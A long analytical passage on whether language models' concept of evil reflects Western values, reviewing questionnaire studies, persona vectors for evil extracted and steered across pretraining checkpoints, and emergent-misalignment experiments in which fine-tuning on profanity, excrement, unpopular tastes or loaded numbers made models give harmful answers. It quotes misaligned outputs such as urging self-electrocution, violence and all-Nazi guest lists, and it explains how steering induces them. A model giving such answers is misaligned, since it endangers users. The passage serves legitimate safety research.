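Jung and colleagues also checked whether questionnaire scores predict what models do. They asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and had GPT-4o judge which moral concerns the advice supported. Models with higher purity scores were hardly more likely to give advice that supported purity. The sexism test predicted behavior even less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet it praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit" in a reference letter, the kind of wording that can count against women in hiring.

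This test depends on differences between models. If the models barely differ on purity, their ranking is mostly noise, and rankings from two sound tests would still disagree. Didenko and colleagues describe another study, STONIC, that avoids this problem by comparing the order of values within each model. The typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and what it wrote about concrete situations was only 0.04. The figure comes from 14 models, all with open weights, but it suggests that a questionnaire can be a very poor guide to what a model writes.

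### Which evidence holds up

Defenders of the Western view reply that a skew found in questionnaires, advice and stories is unlikely to come from a flaw in one method. Stories offer only weak support for this reply, since Wu and Piper found flattening in them. Advice is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the order of answer options or on a scale that favours agreement. The assistants Jeripity Venkata studied favoured the individual's own choice in most family matters, although other models scored the advice.

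Didenko and colleagues offer a different defence. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. Changing a model's role or the topic could shift its score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. The order also held when the researchers switched from English to Russian or changed how random the answers were, which they tried with 11 of the models.

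The stable ranking of the models may be partly an artefact of the order in which the choices appeared. The researchers never swapped the two choices in the main test, and the choice that raised a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score high under every condition. A pilot study found no substantial effect of the order of the choices, but its details are lost. The researchers also tested no people, so a stable ranking among models cannot show that any of them resembles Westerners.

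The WVS answers about particular acts are better evidence of a model's morality than one might expect. Haslett and colleagues found that models accept homosexuality and casual sex more than Chinese people do, but accept corporal punishment and benefit fraud less. All four questions use the same scale, so a tendency to answer towards one end would move all four answers in the same direction and cannot explain this pattern. The contrast therefore provides a check on this bias, as reversed statements would in the MFQ-2, which has none. Refusals could still distort the contrast, but a change of layout could produce it only by having opposite effects on different acts.

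Precise distances between a model and a country deserve much less trust, and so do average scores for purity. Results for one set of values are also a poor guide to others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only a few of six cultural dimensions, then compared these groups with the ones based on all six. With very few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both people and models. American answers about divorce are therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge a widow who eats fish. CulShield's questions about particular taboos give more direct evidence, but they don't test whether a model condemns breaking those taboos.

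## How training text produces a representation of evil

Researchers can learn more about where a model's idea of evil comes from by examining its training text and its activations during training, because its answers to questionnaires or to CulShield cannot show this. If the idea is mainly Western, it should change when developers change the mix of languages and sources, whereas an idea that most cultures share should stay much the same even across very different mixes.

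### English text and Western text

Many language model developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. English is the main language of somewhat under half of them. This share is rough because Common Crawl uses a program to detect the languages on each page and counts only the first one it returns. The share is also measured in pages, so a page containing a novel counts as much as a page with one paragraph. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented, and in December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to help.

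Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9% for German. OBDILCI's *English@Web* calls W3Techs a biased source and puts English at only about 20% of web pages. The disagreement matters less for language models than its size suggests, because developers discard most of the text they collect.

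Ai2 discarded much of the web text it collected for its OLMo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of it from Common Crawl. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept only those containing English text. After removing duplicates, it increased the share of pages about science and software, and repeated up to seven times the pages that a quality-rating program scored highest. That program had been trained on collections of explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good pages. A ghost story may therefore have been less likely to stay in the training data than an article explaining why people believe in ghosts.

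Apertus, from a group of Swiss research institutions, is much more multilingual. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English (*Apertus*, 2025). For nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish but not Hindi or Arabic, they also trained programs to recognise toxic web pages and removed the worst 5%. These programs looked for violence, abuse, and prejudice about race, sex, religion or disability. They would have removed some text about cruelty but probably few stories about bad luck or forbidden food. The experiments described below used this first version of the model, not its successor, *Apertus 1.5*, which appeared in October 2026.

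The share of text in each language is a poor measure of which cultures the text represents. An English-language newspaper in Lagos or Mumbai counts as English, just like a blog from Texas. The *Corpus of Global Language Use* sorts 423 billion words from Common Crawl by country as well as language, with separate data for national varieties of English, Arabic and Russian. But a text's country is often hard to establish. Common Crawl (2025) found that 55% of addresses in a 2025 crawl were on generic domains, and Common Crawl (2026) notes that nobody can assign domains such as .com to a region.

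The share of training text in each language also doesn't show the writers' attitudes. For example, an English page about the fear of the number 4 may come from a Hong Kong estate agent who takes that fear into account when pricing flats.

### Knowledge that passes between languages

A model may know more about a culture than the share of its training text in that culture's language suggests, because knowledge can pass from one language to another. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, continued pretraining models on text in a new language and traced how knowledge of four non-English-speaking cultures moved between that language and English. Knowledge moved in both directions when the new language had plenty of text, but mostly into English when it had little.

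The study suggests that knowledge transfers more easily when it appears more often in the training text, and an analysis of that text supports this. English writers seldom mention the customs of small cultures, so a model would have little to carry over from English.

If the pattern held for Odia, the main language of Bhubaneswar, a model that had read about widows and fish in Odia could probably answer questions about them in English. The few English accounts would help it less in answering questions in Odia. Even a small amount of Odia text might therefore affect the answers English-speaking users get. But the study concerns cultural knowledge, not moral judgment.

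### Extracting an evil vector

Persona vectors come closer to a model's idea of evil than tests of knowledge do. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for finished assistants, which they instructed to behave badly or well. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to models without post-training, which cannot reliably follow instructions. They proceeded as follows:

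1. They described a man called Alex, either as someone who wants to make others suffer or as someone with firm ethical principles. They then began a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and let the model continue the text. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 combinations.
2. GPT-4.1-mini judged each continuation from 0 to 100 on how well it expressed the intended character and how coherent it was. The researchers kept only continuations that passed a threshold of 50 on both.
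3. They averaged the model's activations over each remaining continuation, then subtracted the average for the harmless ones from the average for the evil ones.
4. They added the resulting vector to the activations while the model continued new, neutral situations, and had the judge score how evil the text became.

In symbols, let S⁺ be the set of evil continuations that passed the judge and S⁻ the set of harmless ones, and let a be the average activation for one continuation at a chosen layer. The persona vector is

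v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ aᵢ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ aⱼ,

where i runs over S⁺ and j over S⁻. Steering replaces each activation h with

h + c · μ · v/|v|,

where μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer and c sets the strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simpler version, h + αv. At α = 0.5, an assistant steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice, and at α = 2.5 it writes extreme and harmful text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescaled the vector because activations change greatly in size during pretraining. With their formula, c = 0.5 always means a push half as long as a typical activation.

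Here is an example with two coordinates instead of thousands. Suppose two evil continuations lie at (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so

v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), with length |v| = √(9 + 16) = 5.

A new passage at h = (2, 3) has the position

h·v / |v| = (2×3 + 3×4) / 5 = 3.6

along this vector. The harmless average is at 2.8 and the evil average at 7.8, so the passage looks fairly harmless. With μ = 6 and c = 0.5, steering adds

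0.5 × 6 × (3, 4)/5 = (1.8, 2.4).

This moves the passage to (3.8, 5.4), which is at 6.6 along the vector and much closer to the evil average.

The subtraction picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of text. If the first coordinate tracked cruelty and the second tracked disgust, this vector would contain more disgust than cruelty.

### Evil in the first fraction of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints of a small OLMo 3 model, which are copies saved at different points in training. Without steering, the model's continuations of neutral situations scored about 2 out of 100 for evil. The table shows how many points steering added at some of the checkpoints. The middle column gives the results of steering the checkpoint that supplied the vector, and the last column gives the results of using that vector on the finished assistant.

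| Tokens read | Effect on the same checkpoint | Effect on the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | No vector: incoherent text | – |
| 8.4 billion | No vector: coherent text, but not evil | – |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +0.1 |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +1.4 |
| 210 billion | +17.8 | +5.2 |
| 1.25 trillion | +16.6 | +1.0 |
| 5.93 trillion | +19.0 | +8.0 |
| 6.08 trillion (end) | +16.5 | +11.3 |

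An evil vector is available within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may form even earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text about an evil character. When asked at 21 billion tokens what Alex would do about his business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. Steered with the vector, it wrote that he would kill them. Random vectors and vectors made from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the change.

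The researchers write that the effect of steering towards evil levels off by about 12 billion tokens, but in their figures this happens nearer 29 billion, which is still less than half a percent of pretraining. After that, the effect varies between about 10 and 20 points without a clear trend. Humour, by contrast, was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining.

They say the representation of evil appears early because the concept is simple and common online. That is plausible, but they did not investigate which texts the model learned it from, and word-for-word searches like those of Farid and colleagues would probably not find those texts.

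The early vectors do not steer the finished assistant very well. The one from 12.6 billion tokens raised the assistant's evil score by only 0.1 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but too little for a reader to notice. Its cosine with the vector from the end of pretraining is only about 0.3. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the two vectors are related, but the model's representation of evil kept changing. The vector from the end of pretraining raised the score by 11.3 points, so it is better evidence that the assistant inherited something from pretraining.

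The researchers extracted a new vector after each of the three stages of post-training and used it to steer the model at that stage. The effect was 32.3 points after training on example answers, 17.2 after training on preferences and 19.4 after training with rewards for answers that a program could check. Preference training thus roughly halved the effect. The 32.3 figure may be partly an artefact, because the researchers suspect that evil is easier to extract from a model that has learned to follow instructions. The finished assistant was about as easy to steer towards evil as the model at the end of pretraining, though the researchers steered the assistant slightly harder.

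They see these results as support for the persona selection model, a proposal by researchers at Anthropic that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and post-training brings out one of them. This resembles the view that models know many moralities and act on one. However, the experiment followed the same malicious character throughout, so it doesn't show that the model had also learned how a Brahmin in Bhubaneswar would imagine a wicked man.

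### Baumeister's four roots

Evil characters can have very different motives. The psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished four roots of evil:

- Instrumental evil: harm as a means to something else, as when a robber shoots a guard.
- Threatened egotism: an attack on someone who has challenged or humiliated the attacker.
- Idealism: harm that seems morally justified to the person doing it, such as burning heretics to save souls.
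- Sadism: harm for pleasure.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues had another OpenAI model look for these motives in the continuations they had used to build the vectors. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every checkpoint. Instrumental evil was the most common motive in text they produced by steering. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, while the vector was changing fastest, and they conclude that the model learns sadism.

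The prompts could also explain this result, because one describes Alex as finding deep satisfaction in the pain he causes, which is almost a definition of sadism. A model that interprets this description more accurately should write more sadistic continuations, even if its representation of evil has not changed. The researchers compared the sorting with human labels, but their sample included only six cases of sadism and two of threatened egotism.

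The form of the prompt also affected the vector. The researchers tried dialogues and short stories as well as descriptions of Alex. In the finished pretrained model, the three evil vectors were more than 60 degrees apart from each other (cosines below 0.5). Each could make the model's text more evil in all three forms, though the dialogue vector had little effect on stories. Dialogue vectors produced more idealism and very little sadism as motives, while description vectors produced more threatened egotism. The model evidently has several related directions for evil, and the examples determine which one a researcher finds.

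The choice of judge mattered much less. When DeepSeek's model replaced GPT-4.1-mini, the new vectors for each trait had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals. But both judges used the same definition of evil, so their agreement cannot show that the definition is good.

### The same experiment on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small Apertus model. Its earliest public checkpoint had already been trained on 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the total, and they found an evil vector in it and in all 14 later checkpoints they tested. Steering each checkpoint with its own vector added between 11 and 44 points. They used different steering strengths for OLMo 3, so the two models' figures are not comparable. The mix of motives was similar, and sadism again became more common. The vectors changed less over time than OLMo 3's did, probably because the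 first checkpoint came later in training.

Apertus differed from OLMo 3 mainly in the finished assistant, where the vector from the end of pretraining raised the evil score by only 4.5 points, compared with 11.3 for OLMo 3. The researchers describe vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, but the one from 420 billion tokens had the largest effect, at 9.2 points. They also steered harder with the early vectors than with the late ones, so it is unclear when the vectors become effective. Post-training may have suppressed evil more in Apertus than in OLMo 3, but the researchers found that it suppressed the other traits less.

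The two models gave similar results, although one learned from English documents and the other, Apertus, from text in 1,811 languages. This could mean that most cultures share an idea of evil, but the researchers used English prompts and the same descriptions of Alex for both models. Apertus was trained on trillions of tokens of English, so its results could have come from villains in English fiction, whatever it had learned from Hindi or Yoruba. Testing this would require comparing evil vectors from several languages.

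### What the definition leaves out

Moskvoretskii and colleagues defined evil as deliberately hurting people, manipulating them or making them suffer out of ill will. This definition guided the descriptions of Alex, the filter that selected continuations and the scores after steering. If the model had continued a story by having Alex eat his dead dog, the judge would presumably have given it a low score for evil, and the filter would have removed it. Baumeister's four roots of evil could not have revealed the omission either, because all four are motives for hurting people.

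The experiment therefore shows that models learn a direction for malice early, but it doesn't show whether their idea of evil also includes impurity or bad luck. The definition of evil also matters when developers use persona vectors, as Lambert describes, to flag training examples that might change a model's character. A vector built only from malice might miss examples of harmless taboo-breaking, even if training on them made the model worse.

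A different extraction could test what else the model's idea of evil contains. Researchers could describe Alex simply as "evil" or "good", without defining either word, and have the judge check only for coherence. The model would then have to supply the meaning itself, and the researchers could see whether Alex only hurts people or also desecrates graves and eats forbidden food.

They could then measure pairs of short passages along the resulting vector. The two passages in a pair should differ in only one respect:

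| What differs | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A girl pushes a boy off a swing | A girl pushes a boy on a swing |
| Impurity | A Brahmin widow eats fish | A married Brahmin woman eats fish |
| Bad luck | A family in Hong Kong moves to the fourth floor | The family moves to the fifth floor |
| Disgust alone | A plumber clears a blocked sewer | A plumber mends a tap |

For a pair with activations h₁ and h₂, the difference along the vector is

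d = (h₁ − h₂)·v / |v|.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the passages about the swing lie at (5, 5) and (2, 2), and those about the fish at (2, 4) and (2, 3). Then d is (3×3 + 3×4)/5 = 4.2 for harm and (0×3 + 1×4)/5 = 0.8 for impurity, so the widow's meal would count about a fifth as much towards evil as the push. If the plumber's sewer also scored 0.8, the model might be responding only to disgust. The researchers would need many pairs of each kind, because the two passages in any pair also differ in incidental ways, such as "widow" being a sadder word than "married".

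As a second check, the researchers could build a steering vector from the impurity pairs alone, add it to the model's activations, and ask readers who hold the taboo whether Alex had become wicked or merely unclean. English-speaking judges using a definition based on harm could not answer that question.

The results would help decide between the views. If only taboos familiar to Western writers, such as eating the family dog, counted towards evil, the model would have learned a Western idea of evil. If taboos from Bhubaneswar and Hong Kong counted as well, it would have learned other cultures' condemnations along with their customs. If no taboo counted for more than the plumber's sewer, the model's idea of evil would be mostly about harm, as expected if it had learned mainly what most cultures condemn.

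## Whether breaking a harmless taboo can make a model misaligned

Researchers can also look for taboos in a model's idea of evil by fine-tuning the model to break a harmless taboo and seeing whether it then behaves worse in conversations about other things. This doesn't require measuring the model's activations.

The idea goes back to the discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to tell users to electrocute themselves, suggest violence as a way to make money and call for the end of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). In a side experiment, fine-tuning on numbers linked to hate groups, emergency services (such as 911) or transgressive subcultures also led to bad behaviour in unrelated tasks, according to Abram (2026) in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via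 In-Context Priming*.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the training numbers after the researchers told it to play a malicious agent. Its lists included 666, 420 and 13. Writing down 666 injures nobody, but the data recorded an evil character's choices, and the famous numbers may not have been the only part of it that made the model misaligned.

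Models can pass on traits through meaningless numbers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher becomes misaligned too, even after researchers filter the sequences. This seems to work mainly between closely related models, so it may not explain an effect of Claude's numbers on another company's model. Using numbers generated by a simple program instead would have settled whether subliminal learning was the cause.

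The numbers are also bad for very different reasons. This table sorts some of those that Abram later used:

| Number | What makes it bad | Who supplies the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Superstition | Europeans and Americans |
| 666 | Religious sign of evil | Christians |
| 187 | Crime code: murder in California's penal code | Californians, through American slang |
| 911 | Emergencies, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Americans |
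| 999 | Emergencies | The British |
| 14, 88, 1488 | Hate slogans | Western neo-Nazis and white supremacists |
| 420 | Cannabis | Americans |

A model has good reason to treat 1488 as a warning sign, because people who write it usually support white supremacy. Reacting the same way to 13 would be superstition. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of number can't show whether superstition is enough to make a model misaligned. It also can't show much about culture, since every bad meaning in the table comes from the West.

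### Five numbers and a dinner party

Abram separated the kinds of number, but did no fine-tuning. Each prompt contained five short examples in which an assistant was asked to think of a number and gave one. It then asked the model to pick 20 historical or fictional figures for a dinner party. There were ten conditions:

- no examples at all
- neutral numbers, such as 284
- nonsense strings, such as "blarn"
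- memorable numbers, such as 42
- lucky or spiritual numbers: 7, 108, 777, 888 and 1001
- taboo numbers: 13, 23, 69, 420 and 666
- numbers linked to danger or crime, such as 187 and 911
- extremist codes: 14, 18, 88, 1312 and 1488
- numbers from science fiction, such as 1984
- a mixture of neutral, lucky and bad numbers

Abram ran each condition 100 times on three Claude models, shuffling the order of the numbers, and used a program to sort the guests into categories. Abram measured the average number of "dark" guests, such as dictators, Nazis and fictional villains.

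The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, invited much the same scientists, artists and activists whatever came before. Sonnet 4.6, the mid-sized model, shifted most. After the extremist codes, a few of its guest lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Opus 4.6, the largest, shifted in the same direction but only a quarter to a half as much, and it never produced such a list.

The trouble is that Sonnet's guests became darker in every condition except the one without examples. Lucky numbers had this effect, and so did neutral ones. After the nonsense strings, Sonnet abandoned the dinner party in about 40% of its answers and wrote more nonsense. The format of the prompt evidently disturbed the model whatever the examples meant. To isolate the effect of meaning, one should subtract the shift after neutral numbers from the shift after loaded ones:

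effect of meaning = (dark guests after 666 and the rest) − (dark guests after 284 and the rest).

Abram's graphs instead show changes from the prompt without examples, which combine the effects of the examples' format and meaning. Format can't easily explain the all-Nazi lists, so the meaning of the extremist codes almost certainly had an effect. The case that the superstitious numbers' meaning had an effect is much weaker.

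Even the lists of Nazi dinner guests are not quite misalignment. Someone who has just read 88 and 1488 will have Nazis in mind, and a historian might want to question one over dinner. Abram suggests that Haiku resisted because it lacks the rich cultural associations of larger models, but reports no test of whether Haiku associates the numbers with Nazism. It may do so and still be less influenced by irrelevant examples.

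The choice of numbers also limits what the experiment can show about culture. The set includes 888, which is lucky in China, and 108, which is sacred to Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, but not the unlucky 4, so Asian meanings appear only among the good numbers. The number 88 could have tested which culture's meaning a model applies, but it always appeared with 14 and 1488, which mark it as a neo-Nazi code rather than a Chinese wish for wealth.

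### Swearing, excrement and out-of-tune recorders

Three experiments from 2025, all posted on the forum LessWrong, trained models on material that offends people without harming them. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (Hunter, 2025) tested swearing, the clearest case of a taboo. Hunter collected a model's answers to requests for information about Wikipedia topics and had another model rewrite them with frequent swear words but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that were hostile to the reader or added speculation. Hunter fine-tuned a small Llama model on the roughly 2,000 examples that remained.

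The model that scored its answers for misalignment marked down harmless ones for their language, though less after Hunter told it to ignore tone. Hunter therefore read the 75 worst-scoring answers and found only 10 clearly malicious and 2 selfish but not malicious. A model trained on the clean versions gave no malicious answers, so the swearing did have some effect.

Much of the rest was merely rude or odd. The model's answers when offered one wish included a request for the FBI's files on The Doors and a more sinister one for help tracking down a woman who had left the speaker. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. Hunter thought all the answers suited the sort of person who swears a lot, and contrasted them with the "cartoonishly evil" behaviour of models trained on harmful data.

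In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a very small OpenAI model, on 200 correct answers about excrement. In one example, a user asks what they might find on a pavement and the assistant replies "Dog poo". A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the data. Bostock then asked the model eight standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, 200 times each. Most answers were harmless, but a few encouraged users to mix household cleaning products or asked for help in hacking a government database. A model trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions gave fewer harmful replies. The harmful answers were more dangerous than most of what Hunter found, although talking about excrement seems no worse than swearing.

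In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Afterwards, 15.9% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, had notably less effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when they were expressed mildly and explained at length, and the result also held for a Qwen model.

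Liking bad recorder music is not quite a taboo, since nobody forbids it. Woodruff chose these tastes because models that were already misaligned tended to express them. They may therefore be unusually good triggers, and other unpopular tastes may not have the same effect. A reader of the post asked whether the trained model was giving evil answers or merely unpopular ones, since an answer such as selling fake designer handbags for quick money is both.

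All three datasets break social taboos, but they also conflict with how developers train assistants to behave. Developers train models to be courteous and relevant, and swearing or repeatedly bringing up excrement goes against that training. This makes it hard to tell whether breaking the taboo itself caused the misalignment. A taboo such as the Chinese avoidance of the number 4 would be a better test, because Western developers have presumably never trained an assistant to avoid it.

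### A bad character

Hunter's results suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training data, then behaves like that person elsewhere. A commenter on Bostock's post described the process as roughly a Bayesian update, in which each training example changes the odds between possible characters. For a crude character and a polite assistant,

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

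where L for each answer is the probability that the crude character would give it, divided by the probability that the polite assistant would.

Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose the odds of the crude character start at one to a million, and each answer about excrement multiplies them by only 1.1. After 200 such answers, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, which makes them about 190 to 1 in his favour. In real fine-tuning, the answers are not independent pieces of evidence, but the calculation shows how harmless examples could bring out a character who is sometimes harmful. If he is mostly just crude, harmful answers will be rare, as Bostock found.

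On this account, the effect of training a model to break a taboo depends on who breaks it in the pretraining text. In English books, good and bad people live on the fourth floor equally often, so L would be 1 and training a model to choose that floor should not affect its alignment. In Chinese ghost stories, a man who insists on the fourth floor may be reckless or have bad intentions. A model pretrained on many of these stories might have an L above 1, and the same training might make it slightly more misaligned.

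There is good evidence for such characters when the training data is harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, which Rao and colleagues describe as the best predictor of emergent misalignment. The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites a result from Anthropic that telling a model during training that the bad examples are bad can stop the bad behaviour from spreading. This makes sense if the model is working out whom to imitate, because a person who misbehaves on request reveals little about his character.

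Wang and colleagues also found that data written by people was less dangerous than data written by models. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models wrote most of the text in the forum experiments, so real people's swearing or jokes about excrement might do less damage.

### A general sense of "bad"

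A model might not need to imagine a person to become misaligned. If it represents everything bad in much the same way, training it to favour one bad thing could make it more favourable to the others. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for such a representation. They had a Qwen model support or oppose 175 statements, such as one saying that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdict.

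The same direction also applied outside moral questions. Steering the model along it changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative. The direction also separated true statements about the order of the alphabet from false ones, and positions along it correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction for truth. Steering towards one end could make the model argue that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary. Lu and colleagues conclude that models judge what is good and what is true on one scale, and they found a similar scale in all eight models they studied.

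If they are right, bad medical advice, ugly music and the number 666 might all lie towards the same end of the scale. The link to emergent misalignment is still a guess, because Lu and colleagues did no fine-tuning and tested no taboos. The scale could also largely measure agreement, since "support" and "true" are both ways of saying yes. The correlation of 0.995 is also less impressive than it looks, because true and false statements form two separate clusters, and any direction that separates them well will give a very high correlation.

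*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the subject of its training data, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on Woodruff's unpopular tastes. The misalignment directions extracted from the two models had an average cosine of 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees), so training on harmless bad taste had changed the model in much the same way as training on harmful advice.

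But different kinds of bad data should have similar effects if they all act on one sense of "bad", and often they don't. Domingues and colleagues built a test called EMERGE that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, abuse and flattery. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets that other researchers had linked to emergent misalignment. For each behaviour they calculated

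Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that deceived in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, halfway to the worst possible result.

Averaged over the models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 on this scale, and training on one dataset of bad mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Both datasets produced scores of zero on the eight standard questions that Bostock used. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A single sense of "bad" could still be part of the explanation, but only together with something more specific to each dataset.

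### The form of the training data

Li and colleagues explain the effect by how close a question is to the training data, and reject the idea of an evil character. They measured each test question's distance from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer questions. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

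They then changed the form of the data but kept its content. For example, a question about music became a request to write a function called preferred_music_style, and the function returned the text about recorder solos. Across the models and datasets, code versions caused about half as much misalignment as conversational versions. The cosine between the directions for medical advice and bad taste fell from 0.80 to −0.12 when they recast the taste data as code. The model's reaction therefore cannot depend only on the content.

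Their case against characters is less convincing. When they simply told models to be evil, the correlation between distance and evil averaged only −0.08, which they take to mean that fine-tuning does something different. But the correlation varied greatly between models. For OLMo, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning, while for Gemma it was +0.69 with the instruction. A character could also appear most strongly in situations similar to those where the model learned it, as a person's bad habits do.

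Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each problem had two possible answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence, and neither was better. They trained the model to give one answer everywhere, then to give the other on a single type of problem from a single source. The change spread to other problems, mostly of the same type. A habit can therefore spread without any notion of evil, just because it reverses what the model learned in post-training.

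Perhaps, then, any sufficiently strange data can make a model misaligned. Bostock's figures give this some support. Before training, the answers about excrement had an average loss of about 6 nats per token, compared with 3 for the ordinary answers. The loss is −log p, as in pretraining, so the typical token probabilities were about 0.25% and 5%. Because the answers about excrement were far less probable, training on them changed the model more, so the ordinary answers are an imperfect control.

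A follow-up suggests that strangeness is not the whole explanation. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) rewrote Bostock's answers in the language of non-dual spirituality, which holds that all things are one, so that the excrement on the pavement became the same awareness as the person walking by. This data was even more surprising, at about 7 nats, yet the trained model gave far fewer harmful answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it replied that all power is an illusion. A commenter pointed out that the model had probably learned the spiritual style and was barely affected by the excrement, so the result is weak evidence about that taboo. But it shows that very strange data can produce a harmless model, and a serene guru is what one would expect if the model was inferring a character.

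Character and form together explain these results best. The character a model infers explains the kind of misbehaviour, as with Hunter's rude model and the guru, while the form of the data affects how far it spreads. If form alone causes the effect, it should not matter whose taboo a model breaks. But if the model infers a character or has a general sense of "bad", the same data should affect models differently depending on the culture they learned from.

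### How robust the effect is

Small details of a dataset can change the results. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 good examples were enough to restore its behaviour, and it then seemed immune to further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the restored model misaligned again. A set of taboo answers that were shorter than the control answers could mislead researchers in the same way.

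Models also differ greatly in how easily they become misaligned. In EMERGE, the average of Δ over all behaviours and datasets was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, but only 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The last two are the newest of the eight models, but this isn't enough to conclude that newer models are immune. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method, which adjusts only some parts of a model, barely affected Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. Ministral's scores on tests of ability fell by almost 7 percentage points, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may have been incompetence.

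Emergent misalignment is still a real effect. EMERGE compared almost every dataset with a harmless one built from the same prompts, and the harmless ones had almost no effect. The evidence on harmless taboos is weaker. Bostock's experiment took an afternoon and used 200 examples, while Domingues and colleagues only included datasets with at least 4,000 in their main comparison. One of the discoverers of emergent misalignment commented under Bostock's post that even benign fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on such tests. Woodruff's 15.9% is well above that rate, but Bostock's harmful answers were rare, which makes them harder to distinguish from it.

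### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model to break a taboo from outside the West and then checked for misalignment. CulShield has the material for such a study, but He and colleagues trained their model to be more careful about taboos.

Unlucky numbers would be a good place to start because they are easy to swap. The Chinese and Japanese avoid 4, English speakers avoid 13, and Italians avoid 17. Italians do so because XVII is an anagram of the Latin for "I have lived", which implies that the speaker is dead. Researchers could write a few thousand requests for a hotel room, a wedding table or a locker, and have a simple program fill in the assistant's replies. They could make four datasets that differ only in the number used, which would be 4, 13, 17 or one with no bad reputation in these cultures, such as 15. Each dataset could use several related numbers,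 such as 4, 44 and 444, so that the model doesn't just learn to repeat one answer.

This design avoids several of the problems above. No malicious model chooses the numbers, the replies have the same format and almost the same length, and nothing in them is rude. The replies are also advice, and misalignment seems to spread more easily from advice than from code. However, 4 is a much more common number than 13 and usually has nothing to do with death, so the requests would need to mention occasions when people care about the number, such as a wedding with Chinese guests.

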